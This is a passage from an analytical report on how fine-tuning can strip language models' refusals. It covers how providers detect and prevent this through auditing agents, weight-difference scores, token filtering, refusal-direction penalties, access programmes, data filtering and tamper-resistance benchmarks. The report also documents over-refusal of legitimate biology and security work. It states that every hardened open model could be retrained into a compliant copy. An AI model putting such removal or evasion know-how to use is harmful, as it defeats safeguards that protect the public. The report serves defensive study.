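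Single audits of the same model often disagreed, so Egler and colleagues also ran ten audits at a time and gave the results to an eleventh auditor, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further before giving the final score. When the auditors could only read the training file and question both models, this method caught 49.4 per cent of harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6 per cent for a single auditor. If the researchers again used 100 harmless audits, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

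A single audit with those two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the researchers' average fine-tuning job cost $120. Ten audits and a final review would cost a little over $10, less than a tenth of the price of an average job. The fee would be a larger share of the cost for a firm training on 600 invoices, because its job would be much smaller.

The detection rate also depends on which model does the auditing. With the same two tools and a 1 per cent false positive rate, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6 per cent of harmful jobs, compared with 20.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B gave harmless models suitably low scores but could not get the harmful ones to show harmful behaviour. The researchers did not use Anthropic's larger Opus 4 because its protections made it refuse some of the material. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a 2026 model would probably catch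 more harmful jobs, but it might also raise more false alarms, because a more skilful auditor can get a bad answer out of almost any model.

### Why harmless jobs are hard to clear

Some of the auditor's false alarms were simply mistakes. For example, it gave high scores to a harmless job that trained a model to connect proteins with diseases, because it mistook the training data for false medical information.

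Other false alarms were closer to being right. A model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests that the original would have refused, though its answers were not very coherent or useful. Another had learned to write insecure code for teaching purposes, which somebody could misuse. A third was trained on Alpaca, the general question-and-answer collection that Fraser and colleagues also found to weaken refusals. In these cases the auditor had often found a real fault in the model, but Egler and colleagues counted the flag as an error because the customer's purpose was innocent.

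A risk score therefore mixes the question of whether the model is damaged with the question of whether the customer intended the damage, and a provider needs to keep these apart. The provider can withhold a damaged model whatever the customer intended, but a score of 9 is little help in deciding whether to suspend the customer's account. The auditor's evidence can help with that decision because it includes the training examples that led to the auditor's conclusion. If those examples are correctly sorted invoices, the damage was probably accidental.

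Running more audits would not clear the invoice firm either. Repetition removes chance errors, such as an auditor fixating on one odd example, but if the agent really has lost some of its refusals, careful auditors will keep finding the loss.

### How many flags would be right

How far a provider can trust a flag depends on how common harmful jobs are. If *p* is the share of jobs that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

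share of flags that are right = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. With a detection rate of 56.2 per cent, the auditor catches about 56 of the 100 harmful jobs. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 5 per cent of the jobs it flags are harmful.

| Harmful share of 100,000 jobs | Harmful jobs caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
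|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 56 | 999 | 5.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 562 | 990 | 36.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 5,620 | 900 | 86.2% |

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to publish what share of its fine-tuning jobs are harmful. Most customers presumably want something ordinary, such as better invoice sorting, so the upper rows are more plausible than the bottom one.

If 1 job in 1,000 is harmful, automatically blocking every flagged job would turn away about 18 honest customers for each harmful job stopped. That is a strong reason to have a person review flagged jobs before blocking them, but only a weak reason not to audit. At an hour per case, one person could review all 1,055 flags in about 26 working weeks. The audits would cost about $100,000 at $1 each, or roughly $1,800 for each harmful job caught. Customers would pay $12 million for the training if their jobs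 cost as much as the researchers' did.

Reviewers would need more than a score, because a person who sees only "risk level 9" will start approving cases by habit after a few dozen false alarms in a row. The auditor can supply pairs of answers from the original and retrained models, which a reviewer can judge in a few minutes. Customers may not want a provider's staff to read their training data, so a reviewer could start with the answers and ask the customer for permission to open the training file only if the answers are inconclusive.

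About a thousand honest customers would be flagged for every 100,000 jobs, so appeals would be routine. The customer with the rejected therapy assistant could have corrected the data or defended the answers if OpenAI had shown which answers caused the problem. The manager with the January sale could also write a convincing explanation, so a good appeal should end with another test of the model, not just a decision about whether to believe the customer.

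A provider could also run the audit only on jobs that a cheaper test had marked as doubtful. Harmful jobs would be more common in that group, so a larger share of the auditor's flags would be correct. But the eight harmful models in the experiment had got past the cheaper checks, so a provider that audited only doubtful jobs would miss the harmful jobs it most needs the auditor to catch, unless it also audited some of the rest at random.

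Lower false positive rates would help more than anything else. If 1 job in 1,000 is harmful, the rate would have to fall to about 0.056 per cent, or 1 in 1,800, for half of the flags to be right. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an auditor's rate is that low, a provider would need to run it on about 5,300 harmless jobs in a row without a false alarm. An academic group would struggle to pay for that many retrained models, but a large provider already has them.

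### Looking for harmful training in the weights

Three papers from 2026 present methods for detecting harmful training with less information than Egler and colleagues gave their auditor. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract the original model's weights from the retrained model's and examine the difference. Their method, TRACE, uses neither the training data nor the model's answers.

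To interpret the difference, the researchers first retrain many copies of the original model for known purposes. Some learn to comply with harmful requests, some learn to refuse them, and some learn ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. The average change in the first group, μ_C, is the harmful reference. The averages of the other two groups, combined with equal weight, form the harmless reference, μ_N. For an unknown model whose weights have changed by Δ, TRACE finds the values of *a* and *b*, neither of them negative, that bring

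a·μ_C + b·μ_N

as close as possible to Δ. The score is a/(a + b), which is near 1 when the change resembles harmful training and near 0 when it does not.

On four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the score rose almost in step with the share of harmful examples in the training data. In the most informative experiment, pairs of models trained on the same requests, in the same order and with the same settings, but one model in each pair learned to comply with the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. A randomly chosen complying model outscored a randomly chosen refusing one 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. TRACE was therefore detecting what the training taught, not just alarming words in the file.

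In the same comparison, Bao and colleagues report 66 per cent for the method Parekh (2026) developed in *CANARY*. That method compares a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and needs no labelled examples of harmful behaviour. Bao and colleagues ran the comparison on models they had trained, so it may favour TRACE.

These percentages cannot be compared with the auditing agent's 56.2 per cent, because none of them is a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate and the harmful jobs were different. When Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on a kind of harmful training missing from its references, the corresponding figure was only 23 per cent, so TRACE usually ranked the harmful models as safer than the harmless ones. Adding references for that kind of training raised the figure to 72 per cent. This reliance on matching references is a problem for detecting selective removal,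 because an agent trained to accept false dates may look little like a model trained on general harmful requests. A provider would probably need reference models for falsified records as well.

TRACE would still suit a closed provider, which already has both sets of weights and wouldn't need to open the customer's file or query the model. Four to eight reference models for each of the three purposes gave nearly full accuracy, so a provider would have to train between 12 and 24 for each model it offers. Bao and colleagues tested no model above 32 billion weights, so it is unknown whether the method works on the largest commercial models. They also studied only supervised fine-tuning.

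*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) addresses the usual case in which an outside inspector has neither the weights nor the training file. The auditor can query the original and retrained models and see the probabilities each assigns to its most likely next tokens. The auditor then works through a list of tasks that someone may have tampered with, which for an accounting agent would have to include posting dates. The method also requires access to the original model and to token probabilities, which a firm might not willingly give an inspector.

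### Protecting refusals while the model trains

Because a provider runs the training, it can also try to prevent the loss of refusals. *Antibody* (2026) describes a provider that fully controls fine-tuning and must keep the model safe without making it worse at the customer's work. *Surgery* (2026) argues that a provider which also hosts the retrained model is fully responsible for its safety. A firm that self-hosts controls the training itself and can leave out any such protection.

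Dropping every suspicious example from the training data would remove useful material along with the harmful. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects individual tokens. Like the earlier research on shallow safety training, it found that fine-tuning changed the first few tokens of an answer most. Ignoring the first five tokens of every answer during training made the model safer but worse at its task, and some later tokens also mattered.

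Their method, TOSS, uses two extra models. One has trained on harmful answers and the other on good examples of the kind of work the customer wants. For each token in the customer's answers, TOSS computes

s = log p_harmful − log p_useful,

where the two probabilities are those that the extra models give the token. Suppose the harmful model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the useful model gives it 0.1. The score is log 6, or about 1.8. An invoice category with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 scores about −0.9. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the file and leaves the top 10 per cent out of the training loss. The model still reads them as part of the text, but the training no longer pushes it to produce them.

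Li and colleagues tested TOSS mainly on Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B, using a file of about 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on the complete file, so a score of 50 per cent means no improvement. On two sets of harmful requests, the TOSS version of Llama 3 scored 89 and 88 per cent, compared with 58 and 69 per cent for SEAL, an earlier method that drops whole examples. On ordinary tasks, TOSS scored 68 per cent and SEAL 57. TOSS also did better on Llama 2, but the differences were smaller.

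It is hard to infer refusal rates from these scores. An 88 per cent preference means that GPT-4o usually preferred the model's answer to that of a model whose training file was about one-fifth harmful, which is a low bar. It does not mean that the model refused 88 per cent of harmful requests. TOSS caused no measured loss in task performance here, but the provider has to train two more models and run both over each customer's file. The provider can reuse the selected data for other models that divide text into the same tokens. When Li and colleagues did this with a smaller Llama, the gains shrank but did not disappear.

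The second approach restricts what the training can change and leaves the data alone. As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Earlier research traced refusals to a few directions in these states. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) found in *RefusalGuard* that ordinary fine-tuning moves hidden states away from those directions, so that a harmful request activates them less strongly, and also shifts the directions themselves.

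RefusalGuard begins by finding the refusal directions in the original model. It then freezes the model's weights and trains small add-on edits to the hidden states, using the loss

L = L_task + λ · average of ‖P·δ‖².

Here L_task is the usual measure of fit to the customer's examples, δ is the edit to a hidden state, and P extracts the part of the edit along the refusal directions. The second term penalises only that part, so the model can learn to sort invoices as long as it doesn't disturb its refusals. The provider sets λ, the weight of the penalty.

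Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tested five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 14 billion weights. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The compliance columns show the range across three public benchmarks of harmful requests. For the first row, they trained the model on a small set of harmful examples as a stress test and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the other rows, they trained it on harmless data and measured its accuracy on the task it had trained for.

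| Training data | Harmful requests fulfilled, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful requests fulfilled, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few harmful examples | 69–75% | 1–2% | 76.0% | 67.0% |
| School mathematics | 34–39% | 4–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 33–38% | 4–5% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 35–40% | 5–6% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

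The differences in compliance are far larger than the variation between runs that Fraser and colleagues measured, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Protecting refusals lowered accuracy on harmless jobs by about two percentage points on this model and nearly four on the smallest Gemma. An invoice firm might accept that to get an agent that keeps its refusals. In the stress test, accuracy fell by nine points on Llama and ten on the larger Gemma.

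A provider can trade some protection for performance by adjusting λ, the weight of the penalty. In a separate series of runs on Llama, a model trained without the penalty fulfilled 41 per cent of harmful requests and scored 78.1 on ordinary tasks. With λ at 0.1, it fulfilled 12 per cent and scored 77.2. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced compliance to 7 per cent, but the task score fell to 74.9. Most of the drop in compliance was therefore achieved with λ at 0.1, which lowered the task score by less than one point.

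Neither TOSS nor RefusalGuard has been tested on a case like the January sale. Li and colleagues trained the harmful model in TOSS on topics such as crime, violence and abuse, so TOSS might not flag a ledger entry with the wrong date. RefusalGuard might do better if the same directions inside a model produce both its refusal to falsify a record and its refusal of a request for a weapon, but nobody has tested that. Both methods are more clearly useful to the invoice firm, which would lose its agent's refusals by accident and has no reason to resist the protection.

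OpenAI may already do something similar, as Fraser and colleagues suspected. A host may have less control in managed training. Tinker customers write their own training programs, so Thinking Machines could not easily require an extra term in the loss. It could still audit the result, since its machines hold the data and both models during the job. Schulman was working at Thinking Machines when he helped develop the auditing agent.

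RefusalGuard would also preserve refusals that a firm has good reason to remove. If an accounting agent refuses to correct mistyped dates, the penalty will make that refusal harder to train out, because it applies to any movement along the refusal directions. A provider could lower λ for that customer, but this would also weaken the protection for refusals the firm wants to keep.

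## Refusals reduced with the provider's approval

A firm whose legitimate work often triggers refusals can ask the provider to reduce them. The provider makes the change itself, so it has no customer training file to screen, but it must decide whether to believe the customer's account of its work. Amazon offers this as a setting for its Nova models, and OpenAI and Anthropic run access programmes for security and life-science work.

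### Amazon's adjustable settings

In October 2025, Amazon began letting some customers loosen the moderation of two models, Nova Lite and Nova Pro, in one of its US cloud regions. According to Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), customers need an approved business use that involves processing or producing sensitive content, and they apply through their Amazon account manager.

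Amazon will relax refusals in four areas:

| Area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Safety | Dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances |
| Sensitive content | Profanity, nudity and bullying |
| Fairness | Bias and cultural considerations |
| Security | Malware and other malicious content |

Customers cannot pick freely among these areas. They can choose security alone, the other three together, or all four, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings*. Dan Sinnreich, a product manager at Amazon, explained the grouping in a December 2025 conference talk, and Kazuya published an automatic transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Sinnreich said that security companies mostly need the security area, while a television script that features weapons and drugs will probably also contain swearing and nudity. The grouping is convenient for Amazon,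 but a broadcaster that only wants its model to handle swearing also gets a model that refuses fewer requests about weapons.

Some protections stay in place under every combination. Amazon gives preventing harm to children and preserving privacy as examples but does not publish a full list.

Amazon makes the change by training an adapter for the chosen areas and sharing it with the customer's account. The customer copies it to create a custom model on Bedrock, which works with the same code as the ordinary Nova model and costs the same to run. Amazon also adjusts its output filter, which would otherwise block content the adapted model no longer refuses to write.

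Sinnreich demonstrated the result on a record of commands an intruder typed after taking control of a computer. The ordinary model declined to explain why the commands were malicious, but the adapted model explained them and identified the risks. Security staff need this kind of explanation after a break-in, and it doesn't help the intruder.

### What Amazon measured

Hu's *Teaching models to forget*, a July 2026 post on Amazon's technical blog, gives refusal rates for Nova 2 Lite, which is newer than the two models in Amazon's user guide.

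| Test prompts | Refused by the original model | Refused by the adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 86.5% | 32.8% |
| Security | 91.6% | 45.7% |
| Sensitive content | 79.0% | 33.6% |
| Fairness | 51.8% | 23.8% |
| Red-team prompts | 98.1% | 47.0% |

The adapter removed between 50 and 62 per cent of the refusals in each set and reduced the model's abilities only slightly. The model's score fell from 94.1 to 92.6 per cent on following instructions, from 86.4 to 85.2 on mathematics and from 74.8 to 73.0 on writing Python code. A provider therefore can't rely on a drop in ability to detect that a model has lost many of its refusals.

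These are Amazon's figures for its own product. Hu does not give the number of prompts or explain how Amazon decided what counted as a refusal. The drops in refusals are probably too large to be due to chance unless the test sets were tiny, but the small losses of ability could be due to chance.

It is harder to tell whether the adapted model is better, because a refusal rate counts justified refusals as well as "over-deflection", Hu's term for the refusals of legitimate requests that the work aimed to reduce. If the security prompts were all legitimate, the model would still refuse nearly half of them for an approved security company. If many were harmful, the fall in the table includes refusals that Amazon should have wanted to keep. The red-team row is the most worrying, since testers normally write such prompts to provoke harmful answers, and the adapted model did not refuse 53 per cent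 of them. But Hu does not define the red-team set, and the output filter may have stopped some of the answers.

Amazon also claims that the adapted model behaves exactly as the original does outside the areas a customer has relaxed, but it does not appear to have published measurements that support this. The adapter that Hu tested seems to have relaxed all four areas at once, so none of the area scores shows how the adapter affects an area meant to stay unchanged. There are also no figures for the protection of children or privacy. Amazon's claim needs evidence because Fraser and colleagues found that even harmless retraining can unintentionally weaken refusals.

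Amazon could test this claim easily because it already sells security as a separate setting. It could give the safety prompts to a model with only the security area relaxed, which should still refuse about 86.5 per cent of them if the claim is right. The test could also include requests that belong to none of the four areas, such as posting a January sale under a December date. A security company might well use its adapted model for bookkeeping too, and would want to know whether the model still refused such requests.

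### Access programmes for security and biology

OpenAI and Anthropic relax their models in narrower fields, often by changing the classifiers around a model rather than the model itself. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes both methods. Classifiers blocked approved security staff less often when they used GPT-5.5. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive on security tasks. In OpenAI's examples, the standard model would not write a demonstration attack for a published software flaw. With approved access, the same model wrote the attack but would not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to run it.

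According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, but only members of an access programme can use Mythos. If only the classifiers differ, an approved customer's accounting agent keeps every refusal that Anthropic trained into the model, whereas an adapter like Amazon's could accidentally weaken some of them.

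OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, now has two tiers. Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works, and Red covers authorised attacks on a firm's own systems. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely, and warns that buying a contract does not guarantee approval. After approval, an administrator must turn on reduced refusals for particular people or projects, so a firm can limit them to employees who need them.

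Anthropic publishes much more about its requirements for applicants. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Defense applicants verify their identity and describe their work. For Red Team Access, a company with its own testers must name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. It must also attest to background checks and other security controls. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can show recent work. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 people per organisation and Specialized Access to 25. If an organisation that manages access through Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, every group of users there loses access until the organisation is back within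 the limit.

In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers about research with both beneficial and harmful uses, while still blocking help with weapons. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI also reserves a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, for organisations that do legitimate research and have strong security. Anthropic offers Mythos models to life scientists through a separate verification programme, and said it was working with the US government to establish such access.

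In the application form for a further OpenAI programme, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, customers attest that they have misconduct policies and channels for reporting misconduct, such as anonymous reporting or whistleblower protection. They also attest that a named person is responsible for insider threats. These requirements partly make up for the lost refusals. When a model no longer declines dangerous requests, it matters more that a laboratory technician who sees one can report it safely. However, an attestation does not show that the channels work, and a technician may never see what a colleague asks the model.

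| Programme | Who can apply | What the provider considers | When the provider can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Nova settings | Organisations | Business use, with no published criteria | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Individuals for Blue, organisations for both tiers | Identity, intended use, risk and account security | For individuals, when their plan or account security no longer qualifies, among other reasons |
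| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation and research purpose | Whenever OpenAI judges it necessary for safety, security or its business |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Individuals for Defense, organisations for all tiers | Identity and security controls, with evidence of past work for Red Team Access | When Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies |

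Amazon could presumably disable an adapter, since the adapted model runs on Amazon's machines, but the company does not say under what circumstances it would.

### Why a better filter is not enough

Providers admit that they block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate honest users. The system passed blocked questions to a less capable model. Researchers objected as soon as they learned of this, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which then diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology questions in the company's own tests.

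That helped people who wanted to understand a blood test, but Fable 5 continued to block professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic says that harmful and beneficial research can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A classifier given only the request cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone planning a weapon, however well its developers train it. The provider needs to know who is asking and why, which is the strongest reason for an approval process.

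An application also requires a named person to state the purpose. OpenAI's biology terms make false information a material breach of contract and require customers to report any misuse within 24 hours. These rules won't stop someone determined to lie, but the lie must be made in writing by someone authorised to sign for the organisation. A firm that removes refusals on its own machines makes no such statement to a provider.

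### What approval leaves unchecked

Checking who a customer is does not establish what the customer will do. In September 2026, Anthropic announced five cases in which it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Whether or not these scientists belonged to an access programme, the cases show that a genuine professional background is weak evidence of a safe purpose. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic listed the exploitation of exemptions for trusted users as one way an attacker might get sustained help from a model. It considered this unlikely given its safeguards, but that judgement predates the present three tiers.

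Monitoring users after approval is therefore at least as important as reviewing their applications. Anthropic requires most members of its security programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but exempts some organisations. OpenAI also monitors the life-science institutions that it gives special access to.

Applicants often cannot learn why a provider turned them down. Amazon publishes no approval criteria. OpenAI names the factors it considers, but tells individual applicants that its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed Blue access from some individuals after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

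Anthropic does better, although meeting its published requirements does not guarantee approval. In an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic explained that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. Amazon's Sinnreich, by contrast, named law enforcement as one of the fields that need looser moderation. The two companies are relaxing different restrictions, and reading an account of a crime is far less dangerous than attacking a computer network. But a police contractor could reasonably ask why Anthropic regards its customers as a risk when Amazon regards them as a reason to relax a model.

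Outsiders have little part in these decisions. The US government has a say in who gets Specialized Access, the most permissive treatment, because it helps Anthropic review applicants. This review does not give rejected applicants an independent appeal or test whether a model with some refusals relaxed keeps its other refusals. The physician Céline Gounder (2026) makes a broader criticism of Anthropic's handling of the five biology cases in *Anthropic report*, pointing out that the company acted voluntarily and that no law limits such use.

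The secrecy is hard to fully justify. An impostor would learn almost nothing if a provider published how many applications it approves and rejects and how often it later withdraws access. Amazon could also publish refusal rates for the areas where it does not relax refusals, which customers need anyway. With those figures available, an honest firm would clearly do better to use a model with approved reductions in refusals than to retrain one itself, because the provider would have done the testing and could still correct mistakes.

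Approval still helps only firms whose work fits a programme. None of these programmes covers false accounts, so the forensic accountants who want backdated ledgers for training exercises may have to use an open-weight model. The manager with the January sale can do the same.

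## Open weights: what a developer can protect before release

The developer of an open-weight model cannot control how a firm retrains it, so any protection must be in the weights before the firm downloads them.

### What a developer gives up

A firm that self-hosts avoids all of a closed provider's checks, so no outsider has to see its training data, test the retrained model or watch how the firm uses it. Some developers publish classifiers, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, to use as filters alongside their open models. But whoever runs the model can easily switch these filters off, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out.

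The developer also can't recall a copy. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. Casper and colleagues report that the model was downloaded over three million times a month from the sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but a firm that preferred the old one could keep using it.

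People have repeatedly removed the refusals of released models at modest cost. Enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only try to make harmful retraining more difficult. It can leave dangerous material out of the original training data and train the model to resist later changes. Before release, it can also retrain a copy to see how dangerous the model could become.

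### Leaving knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals does not reveal a subject the model never learned. Somebody would have to teach it first. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tried to keep biological knowledge relevant to weapons out of the models, and measured that knowledge with questions on related but harmless material.

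Their filter starts with a list of specialist terms. Any document containing at least two of them goes to a classifier, which checks whether the content is actually unwanted. More than 90 per cent of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document containing at least two of the terms. This cut 8 to 9 per cent of the training data, including a good deal of harmless science.

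The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on the biology questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 training steps (small adjustments to the weights) on about 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected by earlier methods applied after training. Harmless retraining on encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

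The computing power required would not stop a determined opponent, since each attempt took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be harder. The harmless research collection they used, together with related data sets and tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. They have not measured how much harder, or how much dangerous material an opponent would need.

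The protection also fails if the user supplies the knowledge. When the researchers gave a filtered model passages containing the answers, it answered the biology questions well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and a supplied passage together. A closed provider could make use of the same weakness by training a model without the specialist knowledge and connecting it to a restricted database only for approved biologists.

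OpenAI had less success with milder filtering. When training gpt-oss, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology data sets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. With refusals trained out of both, the models scored about equally on biology. A likely reason is that half of a large collection is still plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their list caught. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not settle whether the reduction had an effect.

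Finer filtering may reduce the loss of useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, much as TOSS does during fine-tuning. The method removed unwanted abilities with less damage to other abilities, resisted hostile retraining, and worked better on larger models. But the largest models tested had only about 7 billion weights, and the paper warns that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from examples in a user's prompt.

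### Training a model to resist retraining

Ordinary safety training makes a model refuse as it stands. Resistance training also prepares it for later changes. In one common form, the developer repeatedly simulates an opponent's retraining and adjusts the original weights so that the refusals survive it. If θ stands for the weights and R(θ) for the weights after simulated retraining, the developer looks for a θ that makes

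L_refusal(R(θ)) + λ · L_ability(θ)

as small as possible. The first term is large when the retrained copy complies with harmful requests. The second is large when the original model has become worse at ordinary work, and λ sets how much that matters. The weakness of this method is that R covers only the kinds of retraining the developer thought to simulate.

Researchers who propose such defences usually choose their own tests, so their results are hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion weights each. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The team tried nine kinds of modification on each model, with 40 settings for each kind.

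They scored harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 that rises with how fully and convincingly the model complies. Careless retraining can remove a model's refusals but also make it much less capable, so they counted only copies that lost no more than a tenth of their score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They measured this loss on only 560 questions, so some copies near the limit may have lost slightly more than a tenth.

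All 21 models, including the five hardened ones, could be turned into copies that scored above 0.74. A defence called TAR lowered the worst score the most, from 0.88 to 0.76, but the TAR model scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45 per cent for the ordinary version. In a smaller set of trials, greater size did not help. One kind of retraining brought Llama 3 8B to 0.83 and the 70B model to 0.93.

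Defences did better against weaker retraining, limited to 64 steps on data with 2 per cent harmful examples. The table shows three cases where tuning the defence's settings helped.

| Model and defence | Weak retraining, no defence | Weak retraining, with defence | Strong retraining, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 | At least 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B before instruction training, Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 | At least 0.82 |
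| Llama 3 8B Instruct, a version of TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 | At least 0.82 |

The weak setting resembles a firm that has let a few bad examples into its data more than one set on removing refusals, so an invoice firm could benefit from a hardened model. With another defence, CRL, the average score after entirely harmless retraining was 0.26, compared with 0.35 without it, but CRL had almost no effect against deliberate attempts to remove refusals.

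These worst scores come from the most successful of several hundred attempts per model, so a firm that tried once would usually get a less compliant copy. But a firm that hosts the model itself can try again as often as its budget allows. A closed provider would see each failed job and could suspend the account.

Other outside tests have had similar results. Developers often report that their defences withstand training on thousands of harmful examples, but a review by Casper and colleagues found that the most other researchers had confirmed was several hundred training steps. Stephen Casper also co-wrote *TamperBench* and the filtering study, so the three are not fully independent. Still, their shared finding that protections added after training are fragile fits OpenAI's experience with its own model.

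### Retraining a copy before release

Refusal tests on a finished model show how it behaves before anyone changes it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that assessing an open-weight release also means testing the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss-120b by deliberately making dangerous copies of it, which OpenAI has not released.

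The researchers assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one copy of the model only to stop refusing. They trained others both to stop refusing and to do specialised tasks in biology or cybersecurity, with tools such as a web browser. They then compared these copies with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from other developers.

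Refusal rates for unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while general ability held up. In biology, the specialised copy scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran four more tests and found the copy about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, when R1 could browse the web.

Specialised training made little difference to cybersecurity performance. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the specially trained copies had not reached "High" capability, OpenAI's term for capability that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

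OpenAI was judging its own product, although the SecureBio tests provide some outside evidence. The comparison with other open models probably overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss, because the researchers did not retrain those models to be as dangerous as possible. But the researchers had limited specialised training data, and an attacker with better data might make gpt-oss more dangerous than they did. The study dates from August 2025, so it does not cover more capable models released since.

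Wallace and colleagues also see a problem with judging each release by how much it adds to what is already available. Successive models could each be only slightly more dangerous than the last and together reach a level of danger that nobody would have approved in one step. They therefore recommend also considering a model's absolute capability.

A developer can also keep control of a model for longer by first offering it to a small group or through its own fine-tuning service. Customers' fine-tuning jobs would then show what they want to change. Casper and colleagues note that such a developer would usually accept harmful training files to observe realistic misuse. However, someone who plans misuse and expects the weights to be public next month has good reason to wait, so a trial period without misuse is weak evidence that nobody intends it.

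### Knowledge and willingness

Filtering training data works in biology because the dangerous knowledge is specialised and appears in a small share of documents. But to falsely date a January sale to December, an agent has to know what an invoice is, where the date goes and when the financial year ends. Honest bookkeeping requires the same knowledge, so a model trained without it would be useless to accountants. When a firm removes the model's refusal to falsify the date, it only makes the model willing to use an ability it already had.

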